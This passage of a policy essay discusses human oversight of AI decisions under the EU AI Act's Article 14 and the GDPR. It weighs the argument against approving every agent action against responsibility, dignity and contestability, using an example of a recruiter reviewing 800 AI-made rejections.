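Anthropic offers the clearest opposing view, warning that requiring approval for every action would add friction without much safety. Evidence on approval fatigue supports this. Passi and Singh agree that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review everything. The EDPS cites a similar warning by Crootof and colleagues that a badly designed human-machine system can combine human slowness with human bias.

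This is a good argument against such a rule, but the EU has mostly not adopted one. Apart from the two-person check, Article 14 lets organisations use sandboxes, automatic reviewers, sampling and planned checkpoints. The danger is that cautious compliance departments will choose approval prompts anyway, because a log of 10,000 clicks is easy to show to an inspector.

The argument also assumes that human decisions are valuable only if they prevent errors, but there are at least three other reasons to have humans decide. One is responsibility. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the idea of "meaningful human control" to debates about autonomous weapons, where people wanted someone to bear moral responsibility for a decision to kill. On the theory they describe, a decision-making process supports responsibility only if it responds to reasons and someone owns it. When a recruiter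 confirms 800 rejections in a morning, the process doesn't meet this standard. Passi and Singh call people in the recruiter's position "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term, because they absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

Another reason for human oversight is dignity, one of the fundamental rights it should protect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Someone who loses a job or a benefit may reasonably want a person to consider their circumstances, even if a machine makes fewer mistakes on average. But when the person is less accurate than the machine, other people will get wrong decisions as a result. The case for human review is stronger when the decision depends on judgement, such as whether years spent caring for a parent count as experience, than when it depends on whether a certificate has expired.

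The third is contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. This doesn't require a human to check every case in advance. If 5% of the 800 rejected applicants asked for a human decision and each request took 15 minutes, the recruiter would need 10 hours instead of 40. Under the GDPR, an employer could rely on contestability alone only if an exception to Article 22 applied. It would also miss applicants who didn't know that the AI had misread their CV. According to Hogan Lovells, the Dutch data protection authority therefore considers that people need an explanation of the decision to check their data and use their right to human intervention.
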